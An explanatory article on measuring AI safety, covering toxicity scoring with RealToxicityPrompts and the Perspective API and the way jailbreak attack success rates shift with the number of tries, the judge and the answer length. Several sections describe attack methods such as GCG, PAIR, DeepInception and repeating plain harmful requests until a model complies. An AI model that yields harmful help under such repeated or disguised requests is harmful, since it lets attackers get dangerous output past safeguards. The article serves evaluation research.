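A fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Without the starting rate, no one can calculate how many people received a bad answer. The difficult tests give absolute rates, but those rates don't cover ordinary use.

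ABC7 News nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. The figure apparently comes from the 91% score on OpenAI's self-harm test. If so, ABC7 presented a result on selected conversations as a rate in ordinary use and narrowed OpenAI's criterion from compliance with the company's desired behavior to referral to a helpline.

Even among difficult tests, the rate depends on which conversations are included. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the same update but reports self-harm in two parts. The share of unsafe answers fell from 12.6% to 6.7% in conversations about intent to self-harm, and from 19.5% to 11.0% in conversations about instructions for self-harm.

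OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that, in ordinary use, about 0.056% of the model's answers would violate the harassment policy before other safeguards intervened. To produce this estimate, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically. On the difficult harassment test, the same model failed 17.8% of the time, a rate about 320 times as high. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased, but only an enormous bias could close that gap.

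The same system card compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. For example, if a model makes 10 claims per answer, each with a 2% chance of error, about 18% of its answers contain an error. If the chance of error per claim falls by 23% but the number of claims rises to 13, the share is still about 18%.

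Difficult tests and live measurements can rank the same two models differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the difficult mental-health test and slightly better in early live trials, although OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the live result.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports a larger discrepancy. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of answers that violated policy rose from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesired answers in live trials and said it would investigate the difference.

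One possible explanation is that the live trials were too small to detect a change. In a trial of a million messages, about 500 would show signs of suicidal thoughts at OpenAI's 2025 rate. If 1% of the answers to those messages were bad, the trial would contain 5 bad answers. A model with a 50% higher rate of bad answers would produce 7 or 8, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that the simulated users were adversarial, so the new model may have become worse mainly in conversations that few real people have.

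## Toxic text: the RealToxicityPrompts scores

Testers can check an answer for copying by comparing it with an original text, but there is no original to compare an insult with. Instead, they usually have a classifier give each text a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to see it as toxic. For years, most researchers got these scores from the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

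In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the service to measure how often five language models continued ordinary web sentences with toxic text. Those models are long obsolete, but later researchers kept using the prompts and the paper's two main metrics.

### How the test works

The researchers built and ran the test in four steps:

1. Score sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and draw 25,000 from each quarter of the scale.
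2. Split each sentence in half and use the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. Score the prompt separately and call it toxic if it reaches 0.5.
3. Let the model write 25 random continuations of each prompt, of up to 20 tokens each.
4. Score each continuation without its prompt.

Toxic sentences are rare online, so step 1 gives them far more weight than they have on the web. About 22% of the prompts are toxic.

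The first headline number is expected maximum toxicity. For each prompt, the tester takes the highest of the 25 scores, then averages these maxima over all prompts. The second is toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If s_ij is the score of continuation j of prompt i, and there are N prompts:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σ_i max_j s_ij

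toxicity probability = (number of prompts with max_j s_ij ≥ 0.5) / N

Both numbers depend only on the worst continuation of each prompt. They would be the same whether the other 24 were harmless or nearly as bad.

For GPT-3, expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic prompts. Toxicity probability was 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on non-toxic prompts. If the chance of a toxic continuation is the same for every non-toxic prompt, the at-least-once formula gives 50% when that chance is only 2.7% per continuation, so the 50% doesn't mean that half of GPT-3's continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic.

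### Five tries or 25

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that ranks models from many developers, uses 1,000 of the same prompts but only five continuations of each. It also reports the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists HELM's results for 37 models, including the version of GPT-3 that Gehman and colleagues had tested. The next table compares the two tests on toxic prompts.

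| GPT-3, toxic prompts | RealToxicityPrompts (2020) | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations per prompt | 25 | 5 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 87% | 31% |
| Toxic continuations | – | 10.5% |

The number of tries could explain most of the gap between 31% and 87%. If five tries give 30.5%, then 25 tries give at most 1 − 0.695^5, or about 84%. The actual figure would be lower, because some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to toxic text. HELM also used different decoding settings, scores the service produced at a later date, and the score for the first section of a text instead of the whole.

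A difference in the number of tries also affects Gehman and colleagues' own comparison of ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. On toxic prompts, PPLM, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier as it writes, had a toxicity probability of 49%, and further training on non-toxic text had 59%. But the researchers say they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM because each took 14 seconds (although the caption of their results table gives 25 for every method). With 25 tries, PPLM's figure could have been anywhere from 49% to 81%, so the comparison doesn't establish which method works better.

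### When the mean, the maximum and the share disagree

Suppose models E and F each write five continuations of the same prompt. E's continuations score 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.10. F's continuations score 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Maximum score | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Share above 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| At least one above 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
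| Share above 0.6 | 0% | 20% |

E looks worse than F by the mean and by the share of continuations scoring above 0.5, but F looks worse by the maximum. Toxicity probability is the same for both. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 reverses their order by share, because three of E's scores lie just above 0.5. The mean and the share can also disagree. If all five of E's continuations scored 0.45, E would still have the higher mean, but none of them would count as toxic.

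The HELM results contain a similar reversal between OpenAI's text-curie-001 and the open model GPT-J 6B.

| HELM, toxic prompts | text-curie-001 | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.337 | 0.372 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 24.7% | 27.4% |
| Toxic continuations | 10.7% | 8.5% |

GPT-J produced at least one toxic continuation for more of the prompts, but text-curie-001 produced a larger number of toxic continuations. Prompts with at least one toxic continuation had an average of about 2.2 for text-curie-001 and 1.6 for GPT-J (the last row divided by the one above it, times five). Both averages may be too low, because HELM counts identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once but still divides by five.

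The reversal could be due to chance. If 22% of HELM's prompts are toxic, as in the full dataset, the gap between 24.7% and 27.4% is about six prompts. But the same reversal can occur in a test of any size if one model's toxic continuations cluster on fewer prompts than the other's.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability, so that 0.5 would mean an even chance that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw set the scale using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. The probability is therefore right only where half of all texts are toxic. For a score s and a share π of toxic texts, the odds that a text is toxic are:

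s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π)

If only 5% of a model's answers are toxic, an answer that scores 0.5 has a 5% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 32% chance. These figures assume that the scores of toxic and non-toxic texts are each distributed as they are in Jigsaw's set.

The score doesn't measure severity either. A mild swearword may score higher than a veiled threat because the classifier assigns it a higher probability of being toxic. Gehman and colleagues interpret a higher expected maximum as more toxic text in the worst case, but it may only mean that the classifier assigned a higher probability to text that was no more severe.

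RealToxicityPrompts also reports that the researchers agreed with the classifier 88% of the time on 100 web documents and 80% of the time on 100 GPT-2 outputs. The correlation between their judgments and the classifier's scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 outputs. Jigsaw had trained the classifier on comments written by people, which may be why it did less well on a model's writing.

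Scores also vary by language. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, had an early version of GPT-4 write insults in 18 languages. The German insults averaged 0.602 and the English ones 0.406. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers ran all the answers through translation into English before scoring them, with averages of 0.395 and 0.387. Translation may have softened the German insults, but Hartmann and colleagues cite separate evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. On ten other prompts, the German answers still scored higher after translation, at 0.357 against 0.251.

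### Longer answers

RealToxicityPrompts stops each continuation at 20 tokens, while chatbots often write hundreds of words. To test the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues sent 20 requests for insults to GPT-4, including one for an insult that used alliteration. They made each request once with no set length, once for about 100 words and once for about 500.

| Length requested | Mean score | Highest score | Average words |
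|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.892 | 20 |
| 100 words | 0.463 | 0.750 | 74 |
| 500 words | 0.382 | 0.674 | 528 |

The researchers had expected that longer answers might be more toxic, but they concluded that asking for more words does not raise toxicity. However, a score for a whole answer doesn't measure how many insults it contains.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer's score is the average of its sentences' scores, and that each toxic sentence scores 0.9 and each harmless one 0.1. A three-sentence answer with two toxic sentences then scores 0.63, while a twelve-sentence answer with four toxic sentences scores 0.37. The longer answer has twice as many toxic sentences, but only the shorter one counts as toxic at the 0.5 threshold.

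Judging each sentence separately has the opposite effect, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a toxic sentence. GPT-5.5's answers likewise had more chances to contain an error because they made more claims. Length alone can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the tester scores the whole answer or only its worst sentence.

Harmless text lowers a passage's Perspective score, although Perspective is a neural network and doesn't simply average sentences. Talas and Hutchings found this in 2023 while studying song lyrics on a cybercrime forum for *Hacker's Paradise*. A post full of swearing scored only 0.18, but the score rose to 0.63 when they deleted a few polite lines of comment from the top.

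Talas and Hutchings then put increasing amounts of harmless text in front of other posts. The scores fell until the added text reached 501 characters, after which the text after it no longer affected them. The service accepted much longer texts without an error but apparently scored only the first 501 characters. They found no public mention of this limit and reported it to Google as a bug.

The limit may have come with a new classifier. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a multilingual model that Jigsaw first used for ten added languages and planned to extend to its other languages. Its developers measured its speed on inputs of 512 bytes, about 500 characters of English.

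If the limit also applied to Zhang and colleagues' test, the scores for the 528-word answers cover only about the first sixth of each answer. A long answer may well start with a harmless introduction, so the mean could be lower because the insults come after the scored part, rather than because there are fewer of them.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the service treats long texts differently. They pasted each short answer 25 times, and the scores rose slightly. But this check can't detect dilution, because every copy was as insulting as the first. With a 501-character limit, the service would also have scored only about four of the 25 copies.

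For long answers, it is safer to split the text into sentences, score each one, and report both the share of toxic sentences and the share of answers that contain at least one. Scoring sentences separately can miss insults that depend on the sentence before.

### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving the versions numbers, and it did not announce every change. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by sending old texts to the service again. Gehman and colleagues had scored their prompts by September 2020. In February 2023, the same prompts got much lower scores:

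- The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper says 49%).
- The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.
- Of the full sentences, 25,000 had originally scored 0.75 or more. Only 5,228 still did.

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one defining arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several of the prompts whose scores rose most contain swearwords joined to other words, which the older classifier had missed. The newer scores are probably more accurate, but they are not directly comparable with the old ones.

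Pozzobon and colleagues then recalculated the results for Gehman and colleagues' five models in three scenarios:

1. Both prompts and continuations keep their published scores.
2. The continuations get new scores, but the old scores still decide which prompts count as toxic.
3. Both get new scores.

Moving from the first scenario to the second lowered the results for every model. In a summary of the study, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although the text was the same.

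Rescoring the prompts as well raised the results again, especially for toxic prompts, because borderline prompts changed groups. Suppose two toxic prompts have maxima of 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-toxic prompts both have maxima of 0.2. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.2. If the prompt with 0.4 moves to the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.8 and about 0.27, even though no continuation's score has changed. Most later studies used the second scenario, which mixes two definitions of toxicity and makes models look less toxic than the third does.

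Such changes matter most when a new model's recent scores are compared with an old model's outdated ones. HELM added models over several months and kept each model's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, and 24 models changed rank. The next table shows some of the larger changes in rank, with the least toxic model ranked first.

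| Model | Toxic fraction before | After | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | +12 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | +5 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | −2 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | −3 |
| Anthropic's model | 9.3% | 9.5% | −5 |

Text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, and from 34th to 23rd by expected maximum toxicity. Microsoft's model fell two places because others overtook it, although its own rate did not change.

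The ranks exaggerate the size of the changes. Text-curie-001 gained its 12 places with a fall of only 1.7 percentage points, because many models in that part of the ranking had nearly equal rates. The least toxic models, most of them from Cohere, hardly moved. (Pozzobon and her coauthors worked for Cohere and its research lab.)

The same problem can make a new safety method look better than it is. The developers of UDDIA, a 2022 method for making models less toxic, compared it with older methods using scores from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but its position relative to the older methods got worse, because part of its original advantage had come from comparing its newer, lower scores with their older, higher ones.

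### After Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Perspective stopped taking new access requests in February.

After that date, nobody will be able to score a new model's answers on Perspective's scale or rescore old ones. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that had used the service to evaluate language models. To preserve a fixed record, they released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

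No single service has replaced it. Hartmann and colleagues compare the main candidates:

- **Detoxify** is an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw published for competitions. It covers seven languages, against Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
- **OpenAI's moderation endpoint** is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind its name, so scores could shift without notice, as Perspective's did.
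- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are language models that anyone can download. The tester writes the definition of harm into the prompt, so two testers with the same model may measure different things.

A score of 0.5 from one of these classifiers may not match a 0.5 from Perspective. Anyone who switches has to rescore the old models' answers with the new classifier, which is possible only if someone kept them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' answers with the scores and the date of scoring. An advantage of a downloadable classifier is that a tester can keep one exact version and reuse it years later.

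### Toxic wording and harmful help

Some researchers have used toxicity scores as a general measure of a model's safety. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure toxic wording and harmful help separately. They gave 26 models requests designed to get around safeguards. GPT-4o judged whether each answer helped with the harmful request, which gave an attack success rate, and Perspective scored the answer's wording for toxicity.

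The attack success rate was 30% for Claude Sonnet 4, 37% for DeepSeek-V3 and 48% for DeepSeek-R1. The requests covered harassment, fraud, hacking and copyright violations, and an answer can help with the last three without using rude words. DeepMath-Zero, for example, gave harmful answers to 94% of the copyright requests, but a pirated chapter gets a high toxicity score only if its text is abusive.

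The two measures can therefore rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model G helps with 40 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the rest, always in polite, neutral prose. Model H helps with 5, also politely, but insults the user in 30 of its 95 refusals. G's rate of harmful answers is 40% and H's is 5%. If the classifier makes no mistakes, G's share of toxic answers is zero and H's is 30%.

Harmless answers can also score high because they discuss offensive language. Zhang and colleagues scored 52,002 GPT-4 answers to everyday requests, and only 13 scored above 0.5. Some of those 13 were real insults that the prompt had asked for, but one was a reply to someone who wanted a substitute for the word "stupid".

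A polite refusal lowers both measures. On the 20 requests for insults, GPT-3.5 had a mean toxicity score of 0.334 and GPT-4 had 0.478. GPT-3.5 answered 86% of the time, while GPT-4 always answered. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in scores mainly to GPT-3.5's refusals. But even if every refusal scored zero, GPT-3.5's remaining answers would average only 0.39. Refusals would then explain less than half of the gap, unless GPT-3.5 refused the requests that would have drawn the worst insults.

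## Harmful requests: counting answers or counting requests

A model can give dangerous help in polite prose, so testers need to measure how much its answers help as well as how they are worded. The usual measure of help is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a test obtained an answer judged harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the denominator is normally the number of attacker goals, such as 100 forbidden requests, rather than the number of attacks or answers, however often the tester tries each request. A model that refuses nearly everything also gets a low rate, but it is less useful to ordinary users.

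### Two shares from the same test

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests ten times each, and 50 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. The share of harmful answers is 5%. The attack success rate, which is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, is also 5% if five requests produced all 50, but 50% if 50 requests produced one each. In general, when each request gets n answers and a share r of all answers is harmful, the attack success rate is between r and nr, capped at 100%.

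To save money, many testers stop trying a request once it produces a harmful answer. Stopping early doesn't affect the attack success rate, but it distorts the share of harmful answers. In the example with five requests that the model always complies with, the tester would collect 955 answers instead of 1,000, and only 5 of them would be harmful. The share of harmful answers would fall from 5% to 0.5% for the same model.

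Some studies use the name for the share of attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition and divides successful attacks by all chats with a model. Contestants succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 0.5% of about 12,000 with Claude Opus 4.5. The share of goals that at least one contestant achieved could be far higher.

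With one prompt and one answer per request, the share of answers that are harmful equals the share of requests that get a harmful answer. HarmBench, a public test with 510 harmful requests, was meant to be used this way. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used greedy decoding and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They built HarmBench partly because they had found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. Results from those set-ups were hard to compare, and differences in the number of tries are still one of the main reasons.

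### One answer against 392

The comparison of 89% with 31% that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comes from a 2023 test of Llama 2 13B by Huang and colleagues. For their own method, Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues drew eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it counted. The rival method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), produced a series of up to 500 prompts for each request, but Huang and colleagues generated only one answer, to the last prompt.

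Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would try 392 of the GCG prompts and count a request as a success if any of them worked. They didn't run it, so nobody can tell from the published figures which method is better.

Their own experiment is relevant to a related claim, that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable. The one-answer rate stayed near 20% under most of the 49 settings while the best-of-49 rate rose. A user who asks once is therefore about equally likely to get a harmful answer under most of the settings, and the more random ones raise that chance only for a user who asks many times.

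A jailbreak with 50 tries should therefore at least beat the plain request repeated 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues. That study had compared 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each.

| Method on Llama 2 7B | Answers per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request (Chu and colleagues) | 1 | 31% |
| Plain request (Chouldechova and colleagues) | 50 | 83% |
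| Best of the 17 jailbreaks | About 50 | 88% |
| Most of the other jailbreaks | About 50 | Below 60% |

Most of the jailbreaks did worse than simple repetition. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between repetition and the best jailbreak may not be real. All these rates probably overstate harm, because some of the 160 requests are innocuous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one was for something that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibits.

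Nguyen and colleagues also repeated plain requests, using 50 that are more clearly harmful. When Llama 2 7B answered each request once, none of their three judges found a harmful answer. When it answered each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, a language model following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the number at about 21.

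Finding no harmful answers in one try at each of 50 requests is consistent with 25 of those requests producing at least one harmful answer in 100 tries. If every try had a 0.69% chance of producing a harmful answer, about half of the requests would produce at least one in 100 tries. A test with one try per request would then find none about 70% of the time.

### How extra tries reorder attack methods

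Changing the number of answers allowed per request can also change which method looks stronger. On Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed one answer per request for a method called DeepInception and up to 25 for one called rewriting. DeepInception scored 32% and rewriting 64%. When each method was allowed up to five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so having fewer answers may not explain all of the drop in its score.

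The order can reverse even when both methods always get the same number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 HarmBench requests. With one try per request, a method called ADV-LLM succeeded more often than one called text augmentation. By 15 tries text augmentation was ahead, and it stayed ahead at much larger numbers:

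| Method | Success within 200 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation | 83.3% | 92.6% |

Increasing the number of tries from 200 to 1,000 reduced the share of requests on which no try succeeded by a quarter for ADV-LLM (from 33.1% to 24.8%) and by more than half for text augmentation (from 16.7% to 7.4%). ADV-LLM probably works well on some requests and almost never on others, while text augmentation has a small chance of working on nearly all of them.

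Feng and colleagues model this by assuming that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For a large number of tries N, the attack success rate is then approximately:

1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Making five times as many tries multiplies the remaining share by 5^(−a), so only a determines how fast it shrinks. The declines in the table correspond to an a of about 0.18 for ADV-LLM and 0.51 for text augmentation. This is the power law for repeated tries, in which the number of requests with a tiny chance of success determines the exponent.

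The formula lets a tester estimate the rate at 1,000 tries from only 100 tries per request. Across three methods, two models and two judges, the estimates were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the at-least-once formula, was off by 12.0 points. It underestimates the rate because it counts a request with no successes in 100 tries as having no chance of success. A request with a 0.2% chance of success per try has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

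With very large numbers of tries, most rates end up near 100%, which makes methods harder to compare. Against Llama 3.1 8B, text augmentation reached 97.6% within 1,000 tries and a third method, Jailbreak-R1, reached 98.7%. The difference is clearer in the number of tries needed to reach 95%, which was 484 for text augmentation and 320 for Jailbreak-R1.

### Where the answer is cut off

All these rates depend on how answers are judged, and for years the most common method was to search them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The result depends on how much of the answer the tester lets the model generate. If a model writes 60 tokens of introduction and then declines, a test that stops at 50 tokens records a success, while one that stops at 100 records a refusal.

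Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of tokens generated could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under keyword matching. Earlier papers had used different numbers of tokens, so Mazeika and colleagues called comparisons between those papers "effectively meaningless". Under greedy decoding, a longer limit can lower this rate but can't raise it, because extra text may add a refusal phrase but can't remove one. Studies with short limits will therefore tend to report higher attack success rates.

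HarmBench fixed answer length at 512 tokens, or just under 400 words of English, and replaced the keyword list with a trained classifier whose results depend less on length. HarmBench also tested judges on answers that refuse and then comply anyway, random harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request. A keyword list would usually misjudge all three, counting the first kind as refusals and the other two as successes.

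The fixed length did not become a general standard. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that studies still use different lengths. They argue for judging the whole answer, up to the point where the model stops. This is closest to what a user receives, and it is the only choice that measures models with long introductions fairly, because a fixed limit may cut off their answers before the harmful part begins.

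### Correcting for a judge's errors

With one answer per request, the measured attack success rate is on average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Here α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR (true positive rate) the share of them that the judge catches, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. A tester who knows TPR and FPR can solve this for α and undo the error:

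α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge's labels give harm rates of 46% and 60% for two equally unsafe models. The judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, so the corrected harm rate is (46 − 16)/(76 − 16), or 50%. On the second model, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the corrected harm rate is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), also 50%.

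The correction works only if the judge's error rates are measured separately for each model. If the tester had measured the judge on a mixture of both models' answers, found a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, and applied those averages to both models, the corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, and TPR is higher than FPR, its errors don't change the models' order except by chance. They do shrink the gap between the models, because the formula multiplies it by TPR − FPR. It is therefore important to check whether the judge's error rates differ between the models, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

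Judges' error rates probably do differ between models in practice. Beyer and colleagues used two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and a StrongREJECT classifier, to label 5.27 million answers. The difference between the two judges' rates varied by up to 24% between models, even though the four models compared all derive from Mistral 7B. For particular attack methods, the judges differed by up to 25%. Unless the two judges are built on different definitions of harm, at least one must make more errors on some models than on others.

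Some causes of judging errors are known. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models. Huang and colleagues found that their classifier flagged answers containing only an end-of-text marker, so they removed those answers. Otherwise, a model that tends to produce empty or garbled text under attack would have looked more dangerous than one that refuses in full sentences.

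### Three judges and three small models

Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to the same eight attack methods and the same 50 requests. The models were Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, all small and open, and the first two date from 2023. The judges were:

- a keyword list, as described above
- a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on human preferences between pairs of answers
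- the language model Qwen3 30B, following StrongREJECT's written scoring instructions, here called the rubric

Scores differed most for the method that translates requests into less common languages. It scored 96.0% by the keyword list, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. Of the eight methods, it ranked first by the keyword list and the classifier, and last by the rubric.

The rubric is not the strictest judge for every method, so no fixed conversion could turn one judge's rates into another's. For DeepInception, the classifier counted no successes in 150 combinations of request and model, while the rubric counted 56, or 37.3%. For a method called PAP, the classifier's rate was 6.7% and the rubric's was 52.7%, the rubric's highest for any method.

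The choice of judge also changes which model looks least safe. The next table shows two of the eight methods, and averages across all eight, which are calculated from the published rates.

| Method and judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, keyword list | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| PAIR, classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| PAIR, rubric | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| Rewriting, keyword list | 66% | 98% | 100% |
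| Rewriting, classifier | 4% | 34% | 8% |
| Rewriting, rubric | 0% | 64% | 4% |
| Mean of eight methods, keyword list | 45% | 87% | 74% |
| Mean of eight methods, classifier | 15% | 28% | 18% |
| Mean of eight methods, rubric | 10% | 47% | 23% |

Under the PAIR method, Llama 2 has the lowest rate of the three models by the keyword list and the rubric, but the highest by the classifier. Someone choosing the safest model from this method alone would pick Llama 2 or Qwen3, depending on the judge.

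With 50 requests, each request accounts for two percentage points, so Llama 2's two-point advantage over Qwen3 by the keyword list is a single request. The classifier and the rubric disagree by more, but for two rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the classifier's 16-point gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna could be chance. Its 26-point gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 probably isn't, though the rubric's 12-point gap in the other direction might be. A reversal is therefore likely but not certain, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

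For rewriting, the keyword list gives Qwen3 100% and Vicuna 98%, again one request apart, while the rubric gives 4% and 64%. The reversed order matters less here than the 60-point difference that the keyword list misses. With rewriting, both models seldom used a listed refusal phrase, but by the rubric only Vicuna's answers were often specific and convincing.

The averages don't show any of this. Vicuna has the highest mean rate and Llama 2 the lowest under every judge, as Nguyen and colleagues also note, but the size of the gap depends on the judge. Vicuna's mean is about twice Llama 2's under the keyword list and almost five times Llama 2's under the rubric.

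The three rates differ partly because multiple answers from the same method were handled differently. The keyword list counted a success if any answer lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier scored one answer picked by a separate model, while the rubric scored every answer and kept the highest score. The rates therefore depend on how answers were selected or combined, as well as on how they were judged. For example, if the separate model picked a harmless answer over a harmful one, the classifier's rate would be lower even if the classifier made no errors.

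The experiment with 100 repetitions is the best indication of which judge to trust. The keyword list counted 100% of the plain requests as successes, the classifier 80% and the rubric 50%, while a hand count found about 42%. Some of the answers that the looser judges wrongly counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. The rubric came closest to the hand count, but that count covered one model and depended on one person's opinion.

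Feng and colleagues found a milder case on larger samples. After 1,000 tries of text augmentation, HarmBench's classifier put Llama 3.1 8B at 97.6% and GPT-4.1-mini at 92.6%. A second judge put them at 88.0% and 88.6%. The models were five points apart under the first judge but effectively tied under the second, where the difference was about one request in 159.

Even with a single judge, details of the set-up can affect the reported rate as much as differences between models do. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable combinations of message format, number precision and filtering rules, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. The rate was 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions placed before a user's request. They also note that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar requests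 runs from about 42% to 58%.

### Developers' figures at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Developers could avoid part of this problem by publishing the rate for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic does this for prompt injection, where the counting unit is a scenario with an attacker's goal. Gray Swan, the firm that supplies the attacks, tests 19 scenarios and estimates the chance of at least one success in 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

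In June 2026 Anthropic reported these results for Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected partners, and two earlier models, all with thinking switched on:

| Model | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

The models have the same reported rate at one attempt, so their order doesn't reverse at 100 attempts. Their actual rates at one attempt may still have differed. A rate that rounds to 0.1% can be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, and over 100 independent attempts with equal chances, those limits give 4.9% and 13.9%. Rounding alone could therefore have hidden a twofold difference that is visible at 100 attempts.

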